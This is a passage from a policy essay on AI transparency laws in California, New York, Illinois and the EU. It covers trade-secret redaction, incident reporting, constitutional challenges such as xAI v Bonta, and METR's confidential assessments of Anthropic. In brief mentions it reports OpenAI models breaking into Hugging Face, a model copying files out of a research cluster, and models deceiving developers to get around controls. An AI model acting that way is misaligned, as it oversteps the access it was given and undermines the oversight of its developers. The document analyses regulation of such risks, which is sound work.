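The developer then has to describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction." A careful developer might explain that it cut two paragraphs on how it filters training data because a rival could copy the method, but a careless one might write only "trade secret". The statute sets no minimum level of detail, and a company could defend the shorter notice by arguing that anything longer would give the secret away.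 Sometimes this would be true, as in Hattingh's example of a testing procedure that a rival could reconstruct from its basic premise.

The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. But SB 53 gives nobody an express right to read it.

The state's Attorney General can challenge redactions indirectly. A large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Since the Act permits only necessary redactions, the Attorney General could sue over an unnecessary one, and the court could then examine the original. Hattingh read the draft bills of 2025 as letting developers redact whatever they considered necessary. The enacted text refers to redactions that "are necessary", so a judge can decide whether a redaction meets that standard. But the Attorney General must first suspect that a redaction is unnecessary, and may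 have little evidence except the developer's own description of it.

A developer can also keep something out of a transparency report without redacting it. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, and the developer chooses what to include in them. If it leaves out an awkward result, the report doesn't show that anything is missing, and the developer doesn't have to justify the omission. The main limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

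SB 53 would not require a company to publish the memo about the skipped safety test, so the company would not need to redact it. If the company's framework promised the test, skipping it would violate the law, which penalizes large developers that do not follow their own frameworks. Falsely reporting that the test took place would probably be another violation. But neither violation would be visible in the published documents. The law relies on employees to report them, and protects some of those who go to the authorities.

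### What happens to incident reports

Developers send incident reports to the state, which does not publish them. A frontier developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official probably could not learn from this why the incident happened.

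SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models caused no reported injuries when they broke into Hugging Face, which helps explain why SB 53 did not apply.

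The public cannot obtain the reports under the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to the federal Freedom of Information Act. The exemption covers the whole report, whether or not it contains a trade secret. The Legislature justified the exemption in its findings by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not mention commercial harm. That reason is good during an attack but much weaker two years later, and the exemption has no end date.

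The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that officials may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The list of recipients does not include other developers or the companies that an incident harmed.

From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies train frontier models that this report may have to be vague. Suppose the office reviewed three incidents in a year. It could safely give that number and say that two involved internal use. If it added that one model had copied files out of a research cluster through a software-installation service, people in the industry might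 guess whose model it was. A cautious official would leave that detail out, although it is the one another laboratory could use.

Even members of Congress can struggle to learn whether a developer has reported an incident to any government. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about three security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully answered whether it had disclosed them to any government body, any affected party or the public. The office also asked which models and types of test Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there were no other incidents.

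### New York and Illinois

The *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes an earlier text of New York's law that entitled the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division to the unredacted safety protocol on request. It required the developer to keep that version for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, doesn't include that right, and its redaction clause is nearly identical to California's.

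But New York's law is stronger in other ways. Frameworks must describe the developer's practices "in detail", and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including rules on sending frameworks to the office. The redaction clause covers documents that a developer publishes, so the office could arguably demand an unredacted copy. A developer might challenge such a rule by arguing that legislators had removed that power from the bill.

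The New York office also has more freedom to share what it receives. It may send other government bodies both incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers must submit, by default every three months. It "may consider" trade secrets when it does so, where Californian officials must. Both kinds of document are meant to be exempt from public records requests. (The exemption for internal-use summaries cites section 1421 of the Act, although the duty to submit them is in section 1422, which a determined requester might try to exploit.)

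Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act" and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can impose confidentiality, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read the material on the developer's premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

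The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act that contains the redaction clause. An unjustified redaction should therefore count as a deviation, though the auditor can't order the developer to restore the text. Hattingh, reviewing an earlier draft, doubted that private auditors chosen by developers would have the interest or expertise to resolve ambiguous trade secret claims. The final rules on independence do little to ensure that expertise. An auditor should handle the skipped safety test better, because the report must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it.

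State officials will get less information than the auditor. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report, and it must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If they ask for access to the report, the Act still gives it to them "with redactions". Yet the Act also exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public records requests, which suggests they might obtain one some other way, perhaps in a lawsuit.

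None of the three laws lets a safety interest override secrecy. Public safety appears in the redaction clauses only as a reason to withhold information. If a genuine trade secret is also the best evidence that a model is dangerous, the developer may redact it and still comply with the law. Hattingh had proposed an exception for such cases and a procedure for contesting redactions, but legislators enacted neither.

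| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty to publish a framework | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Express right to the unredacted text | Nobody | Nobody, unless the new office creates one by rule | The annual auditor |
| Who can contest a redaction | Attorney General, by suing for a penalty | Attorney General, by suing for a penalty | Attorney General, by suing for a penalty; the auditor can report it |
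| Safety can override secrecy | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First anonymized report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California may soon rely more on outside checks. The announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) recommends mandatory independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's development, and wider incident reporting. Newsom has already signed bills that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. Verifiers would presumably need unredacted documents to do this testing,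 but the recommendations are not yet law.

### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives regulators more information about AI models than it gives the public. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document how it trained and tested the model, including how much computation it used, and give this documentation to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they receive, including source code.

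The AI Office could use a developer's documentation to settle a dispute like the one that followed Kaplan's statement about Anthropic's training compute. The Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, if training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so a model trained with too little compute to fall under SB 53 may still face the heavier European duties.

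Developers can meet those duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. They may redact these only where national security law requires it.

The Code requires much less disclosure to the public. Signatories publish only summarized versions of these documents, and only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove "sensitive commercial information", a looser category than trade secrets, and don't have to describe what they removed. If Europeans couldn't also read what developers publish for California, they could end up knowing less than Californians, even though their regulator would know far more.

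The Act itself requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Commission's template for the summary includes a list of the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content collected, with a lighter rule for small companies. This summary, like the one California requires under AB 2013, mainly helps copyright owners. An assessor can't tell from a list of domains how well the developer filtered out dangerous material.

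These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers that break them since August 2026. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Code is not itself enforceable, but a developer that ignores it has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way.

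Under the European system, an authority examines the secret on behalf of the people it might affect. Customers can benefit from the AI Office's review of a developer's filtering rule, even though neither they nor the developer's rivals learn the rule. This works only if the authority has the staff to understand what it receives and is willing to ask for more.

Article 78 also lets authorities request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. This test may favor companies, because a company knows what is in its files and the authority does not. For example, an official who suspects that a developer made too little effort to draw out a model's dangerous abilities may want every record of the testing, while the company argues that a two-page description is enough. To show that the other records are strictly necessary, the official would have to know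 roughly what they contain.

This objection has little force against the reports that signatories must submit without being asked. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if needed. The necessity test therefore seems more likely to delay follow-up requests than to defeat them. Delay still matters because a company is unlikely to volunteer the memo about the skipped safety test in its first report.

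European law has one general public-interest override. Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for documents it holds, and the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure." But the person asking has to show why the public interest should prevail, which is hard to do without having seen the document. The American states' exemptions for incident reports have no public-interest exception.

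### What redaction has looked like

Anthropic makes several kinds of redaction in its risk reports, which set out evidence about the danger its current models pose. For a pilot report from before SB 53 took effect, the company showed all the redacted text to an internal review team, to technical employees more broadly and to METR, an outside organization (Anthropic, 2025). It asked METR and the internal team whether the redactions were appropriate. It also weighed the harm of publishing a passage against the benefit to the public. SB 53 does not require developers to show redacted text to an outside reader or to weigh harm against benefit.

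METR also read more than the public did when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages in its copy that Anthropic removed from the public version. Other redactions are larger. The contents page of one Anthropic risk report lists "[Appendix redacted]" between a section on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights. The appendix's title is missing too, so readers of the contents page can only guess its subject from the sections around it.

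Anthropic's August 2026 report left out an entire incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had a Claude model review the report and published the model's criticisms. According to the review, the missing incident was among the most informative about alignment, Anthropic could have published an abstracted version of it, and "the public record is poorer for its absence." Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

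The reviewing model's suggestion is a good test of whether a redaction is necessary, though a developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, a caveat included at the start of its review. If the sensitive part was the task the model in the incident was working on, for example, Anthropic could have described what that model did wrong without naming the task. Under SB 53, it would be hard to call redacting the whole incident "necessary" if a vaguer account would have protected the same secret.

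Readers could at least see from the redaction that something was missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), found Anthropic's 186-page report moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." He also noted that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to. Readers can't check that presumption. For documents that the Illinois law covers, an auditor could look for omissions, because the auditor can see more than the published text.

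### The developers' case for the exemption

Developers have good reasons to want some exemption. A document on a public website reaches every competitor, including those in countries where an American court order would have little effect. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that companies were still working out how to protect their trade secrets under SB 53 weeks after it became law, though it quoted a researcher who said they were "basically already doing these things." Anthropic endorsed the law partly because it leaves developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

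Removing the exemption could also make the published documents worse. SB 53 largely leaves the level of detail to the developer, who might write one thorough framework for staff and publish it with a few redactions. Without the exemption, the developer would have a reason to write a vague framework from the start, which would guide its staff less well and leave the Attorney General little to enforce.

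Some of the secrets in a developer's files belong to other companies. A data supplier may have licensed a dataset on condition that its contents stay confidential, or a testing firm may have shared test questions it sells to several laboratories. If the developer published this material, it could breach its contract, and the owner might also sue it for misappropriating a trade secret.

SB 53's redaction clause protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets" and does not mention anyone else's. To redact someone else's secrets, a developer could try citing misappropriation law, because the Act separately allows redactions that other laws require. An ordinary confidentiality agreement should not be enough, because it is not a law and two companies could otherwise agree to keep an embarrassing test result from the public. The Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal government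 contract, so an agreement to test a model for classified purposes could override a duty to publish.

Almost all of these are arguments against publication, and they give the Attorney General little reason not to read the original in confidence, as the AI Office can. The developers' best remaining objection is that a state agency might leak the files or lose them to hackers. This fear is reasonable because a foreign intelligence service would want the documents. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the originals at the developer's offices without taking copies, under the same restrictions that Illinois lets developers impose on auditors.

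## Constitutional limits on forcing developers to publish

A legislature could drop the redaction exemption and make developers publish their trade secrets. California has already passed one AI law without such an exemption, the training-data law AB 2013, which xAI is challenging in court. xAI relies mainly on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make anyone speak.

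The takings and First Amendment arguments cover different information. A company can claim a taking only if it loses property. The memo about the skipped safety test isn't a trade secret, so the company would have no takings claim if it had to publish the memo. The First Amendment argument doesn't depend on commercial value, so a company could raise it against a duty to publish almost anything, including the memo.

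### When publishing a secret counts as taking it

In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court established that the Takings Clause protects a company's data as property to the extent that state law treats the data as a trade secret. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. Congress had let the agency publish such data and rely on it when rivals applied to register similar products.

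A law can reduce the value of property without taking it. As Musser explains, courts first ask whether the law eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. If it does, it is a taking. If not, they weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978): how much value the owner loses, whether the law upsets reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the "character" of the government's action. Musser calls the meaning of the third factor "often mysterious", but it includes the law's public purpose.

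Courts developed these rules mostly for land, and they fit trade secrets awkwardly. A company that publishes a secret no longer has it, which seems like a total loss, whereas an owner barred from building on a plot still has the land. However, in a classic taking the government gains something, such as a road across someone's field, while Hattingh points out that publication extinguishes the property. Hattingh knew of no one who had won a trade secret case on this ground.

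Monsanto's case turned on its expectations, which depended on when it had submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the pesticide statute said | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about publishing safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, which the agency had to keep confidential | Yes |
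| After 30 September 1978 | The agency could publish safety data, even if this revealed trade secrets | No |

The data was presumably as valuable to Monsanto in 1971 as in 1975, but in 1971 nobody had promised to keep it secret. The Court found that the federal Trade Secrets Act did not guarantee secrecy, because it bans only unauthorized disclosures. After 1978, Monsanto knew the conditions in advance and submitted its data in exchange for the benefits of registration. The Court said such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking."

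Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop the agency from publishing. The Supreme Court held that the lower court should not have blocked the law, because Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government afterwards. The Court also left it to Congress to decide how much disclosure the public needs to be sure that a product is safe.

### The tobacco case

A similar Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give their ingredient lists to the state health department. According to a case brief on LSD.Law, the department had to make the lists public if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that doing so could reduce health risks. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (2002). Musser describes the ruling as the only one to invalidate an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

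The judges voted two to one to strike down the law, but the two in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Selya thought that publishing a secret destroys the property, and that this was enough to decide the case. Judge Torruella thought that the total-loss rule should apply only to land, but that the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway. As Holland & Knight (2004) note, the dissenting judge, Lipez, agreed with Torruella about the test. Two of the three judges therefore supported using that test, but only Torruella voted to strike down the law under it.

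*Reilly* is therefore less useful to AI developers than its result suggests, but its reasoning still shows what a state should avoid. According to Tobacco Control Laws' case summary, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court accepted that protecting health might be a compelling goal. But it found the law poorly tailored to that goal, and the speculative gains too small to justify the enormous cost of losing the secrets. Massachusetts also gave the companies no substantial benefit in return, only permission to keep selling a legal product.

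That last distinction is weak, since a pesticide registration is also permission to sell a product. An AI developer would still rely on it, because AB 2013 offers no license or other benefit in exchange for the information.

### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of training data that covers twelve topics, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether and why the developer cleaned the data, and whether the data contains copyrighted material or personal information. The developer may give the number of data points as a general range. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, except those used only for security, for flying aircraft, or by federal agencies for national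 security.

The Legislature dealt with trade secrets by asking for less detail. An earlier draft required a description of each dataset. The Legislature changed this to a summary, which the law firm ECJ reads as recognition that a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. But the Legislature did not say how general the summary could be, and xAI complained that it could not tell whether the state wanted 100 words or 100 pages.

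Companies have published only high-level summaries of their training data. OpenAI's groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI's also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, suggests that OpenAI's summary is more general than Anthropic's.

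These documents weaken xAI's case. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with xAI and did not sue. If the Attorney General accepts what they published, xAI would have to explain why publishing a similar summary would harm it more than it harmed them. xAI says the summary it posted the day after it sued reveals no trade secrets, so its real fear is that California will demand more.

### xAI's claims and the judge's answer

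In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI said that it had trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. For legal data, it said, many developers might use court websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal site, and a rival that learned of this source could collect the same material. xAI argued that publication would itself be a taking, because the right to keep others out is the core of a trade secret.

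xAI also argued that all three *Penn Central* factors favored it. It said that rivals would gain what it lost, while consumers would learn nothing useful. It also said that it had expected the law to protect its secrets, because it had started building models in early 2023, almost a year before legislators introduced AB 2013.

The argument about expectations is stronger for some of xAI's models than for others. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in 2023, but released Grok-4 in July 2025, ten months after the governor signed AB 2013. For data collected in those ten months, xAI was in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978. Hattingh doubts the argument even for earlier data, because California already required disclosures about the chemicals in products such as cookware and pesticides, and no tradition protected general summaries of AI training data.

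On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He did not need to choose between the total-loss rule and *Penn Central* because xAI had not identified the property it would lose. He criticized the company's "generalized, abstract pleading" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). According to PPC Land (2026), xAI had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap, and it never alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

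A company can ask to file the details of a secret under seal, so worry about giving it away doesn't excuse a vague complaint. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* reports that Bernal also pointed to xAI's ability to sue for compensation afterwards if California did take its property.

xAI came closer on compelled speech. Courts review such laws with different degrees of suspicion. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and a law that fits it tightly. For commercial speech, courts often use an intermediate test from a case called *Central Hudson*. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. A gentler test, from *Zauderer*, applies to some duties to disclose uncontroversial facts.

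Bernal chose the middle test. Under a 2025 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above him, a law that makes a company inform the public directly generally faces strict scrutiny unless the information is commercial speech. He found that the disclosures AB 2013 requires are probably commercial speech because they give people choosing an AI model information about the product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes him as saying it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. For instance, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data.

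But he also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, because evidence might show that the summaries do little for consumers or that the law requires more than necessary. He found the company's argument that the law was too vague less persuasive, partly because xAI had used "dataset", a word it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its own complaint. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) rightly warns against reading the decision as approval of the law, since xAI had only failed to meet the demanding standard for emergency relief.

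### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. It is a fair question about a statute whose list of twelve topics is explicitly incomplete.

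The court had not published a decision as of 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but the judges could discuss the constitutional questions at length in their decision.

A broad ruling on speech would matter far beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that strict scrutiny could endanger California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Those laws let developers redact trade secrets, which largely answers a takings claim but not a company's objection to having to speak at all. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief asking the court to apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group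 that filed another brief for California, told Transformer he expected the courts to lean towards the state.

On 9 November, the Ninth Circuit ruled separately on companies' First Amendment challenge to California's climate disclosure laws. The court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Judges may treat AI the same way. If they do, a state could more safely require a company to disclose the number of tasks in a test than its opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe.

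### A duty to publish evaluation methods

AB 2013 requires so little disclosure that it may never settle the takings question. A state could instead require developers to publish their full method for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, including their elicitation techniques, which could well be trade secrets. A developer challenging that law would avoid xAI's mistake if it described its techniques to the judge under seal.

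The loss of value would favor the developer if the court looked only at the secret. Suppose a technique worth $20 million is part of a model worth $2 billion, and publication makes the technique worthless. The developer loses 100% of the technique's value but only 1% of the model's. Courts usually judge a land regulation by its effect on the whole plot. In *Monsanto*, though, the US Supreme Court looked at the data itself, which was valuable because competitors didn't have it.

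The developer's expectation of secrecy would depend on when it invented the technique. The developer would have the better argument for techniques it invented before the law, and the state would have the better argument for later ones.

A disclosure law should be easier for a state to defend if its purpose is public safety. Hattingh expects rules on catastrophic risk to survive constitutional challenges more easily than AB 2013, because the public interest in preventing mass deaths is more immediate than the interest in comparing products. Musser adds that states have traditionally had more leeway to regulate property when protecting public health, and that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying for it.

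But Massachusetts was also trying to protect health. In a passage that xAI quotes, *Reilly* requires a state that destroys valuable secrets to show "more than a possible beneficial effect." The developer would ask what the public could do with its elicitation techniques that an assessor bound to confidentiality could not. For the exact instructions and software, the answer is probably not much. The state would have a better case for publishing only how much effort went into a test, which is worth little to a rival. It could also require an official to find a specific public need before publishing a secret, as do the narrower laws that xAI contrasted with AB 2013.

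A duty to publish tests of a model that its developer still uses only internally may face a bigger First Amendment obstacle than AB 2013 did. Bernal's reasoning depended on customers choosing a product, and nobody can buy such a model. The disclosure would look less like commercial speech, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. Preventing a catastrophe should count as a compelling interest, but the state would still have to explain why a confidential report would not be enough.

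### How to write a law that survives

Musser advises legislators who want information from developers to require it as a condition of a benefit, such as a license to operate a model, and not to promise confidentiality. Developers would then be in the same position as Monsanto after 1978, and the government could publish a trade secret if the public turned out to need it.

Some scholars object that this is an unconstitutional condition, because a company should not have to give up its property to get a license. As stated in *Reilly*, the doctrine applies when the benefit has little or no relationship to the property. A federal court in Maine cited that passage, which discusses Syfert, in 2026. Evidence about a model's dangers is closely related to a license to run that model, so a state would have a decent answer to the objection. Its answer would be weaker if it also demanded the developer's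 cheapest training method. Refusing to promise secrecy would also give developers a reason to tell officials as little as the law allows.

Musser's most important suggestion is to give companies a way to claim compensation. The pesticide law sent disputes about payment to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court accepted that arrangement. In *Reilly*, the whole statute was struck down partly because it gave the tobacco companies no way to be compensated. If compensation is available, a court has less reason to block a law, and a company with a good claim gets money. The drawback is that an arbitrator might value a training method at hundreds of millions of dollars, more than a state would pay to publish it. That might be useful, because legislators would have to decide whether publication was worth the money or whether a confidential copy would be enough.

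Legislators can also avoid the problem by regulating what a model does. Musser suggests numerical performance standards or liability for harm. For example, a state could require a model's safeguards to stop a set share of attempts to get instructions for a weapon, without making the developer publish how the safeguards work. Someone would still have to check the result, or the developer could choose an easy test. Numerical standards are also of little use for risks that nobody can yet measure reliably.

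### Expectations that grow with time

Legislators may find these laws harder to write if they wait. Hattingh argues that trade secret claims are strongest where companies have long been able to rely on secrecy, and that the AI industry is still new enough for legislators to shape what it expects. AB 2013 helps shape those expectations even if few consumers read the summaries, because a company that starts collecting data today knows it will have to describe it in general terms.

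Exemptions for trade secrets protect SB 53 from a takings challenge now, but they may strengthen a challenge to whatever law replaces it. Suppose a developer spends heavily on a secret testing method in 2027, and California repeals the exemption in 2030 and demands the method. The developer would argue it had relied on the exemption, just as Monsanto relied on Congress's promise between 1972 and 1978.

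California could reasonably reply that Congress had guaranteed the agency would keep Monsanto's data confidential, whereas SB 53 only lets a developer leave a passage out of a published document. A court might consider that closer to the situation before 1972, when the statute did not address disclosure. Legislators could remove much of this doubt by stating in the exemption that later laws may narrow it, or by giving it an expiry date. Developers would then know, before they invested in a method, that they might have to publish it.

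## Outside assessors who see the evidence and publish a redacted account

Legislators can avoid many of these constitutional problems if developers show their non-public evidence to an outside assessor, an independent body that signs a confidentiality agreement and publishes only its conclusions. Several developers already do this voluntarily.

### From access to publication

The developer and the assessor first agree on what the assessor may see and publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, was commercially sensitive. 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that Anthropic gave the six-member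 team hardware and a place to work, and that the company could not veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic, under earlier terms, could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A veto is still worse for the public than a right to redact, because a company can use it to suppress an unfavorable review without anyone learning that the review exists.

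The assessor then has to keep the material secret, even from most of its own staff. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. METR also warns its staff not to confirm which models they lack access to, because someone who knew that METR was testing a model from one of three laboratories could identify the laboratory from denials about the other two.

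The developer usually reads the findings before the public does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's posts in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. A company could therefore keep a worrying test result out of the public version but couldn't make METR describe the result as reassuring.

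The last step is for the assessor to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information, as METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to do. Readers need this because they can't tell from a gap whether the missing passage was trivial or essential. If METR reports that nothing important is missing, readers can check its reasoning against the published evidence. Otherwise, they know they are relying on METR's judgment.

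### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 was an unusually hard case for this arrangement, because it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes metrics from different stages of training, the compute used in each stage, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

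METR's work took about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR had not asked to try the unreleased models and got more access than it had expected, even though Anthropic could decline individual requests.

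Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

The main published evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

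METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss consists of key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

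Some of the evidence METR could publish is much weaker. In informal Slack polls, for example, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also don't measure how fast the company's models improve, since an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

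Someone who saw only the benchmark analysis could therefore believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had almost tripled. METR settled on a factor of about two partly because of evidence that the public can't see, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." The hidden evidence does not seem to have been decisive, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

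METR could have made its judgment easier to evaluate by also publishing the estimate it would have reached from the public evidence alone. If that estimate had been 1.5, readers would have known that the hidden evidence raised the figure, and by roughly how much. A rival would have learned very little from the difference.

### Two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published a second document about Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had released the risk report in August and given METR a private version. The public and private versions gave different impressions of whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research.

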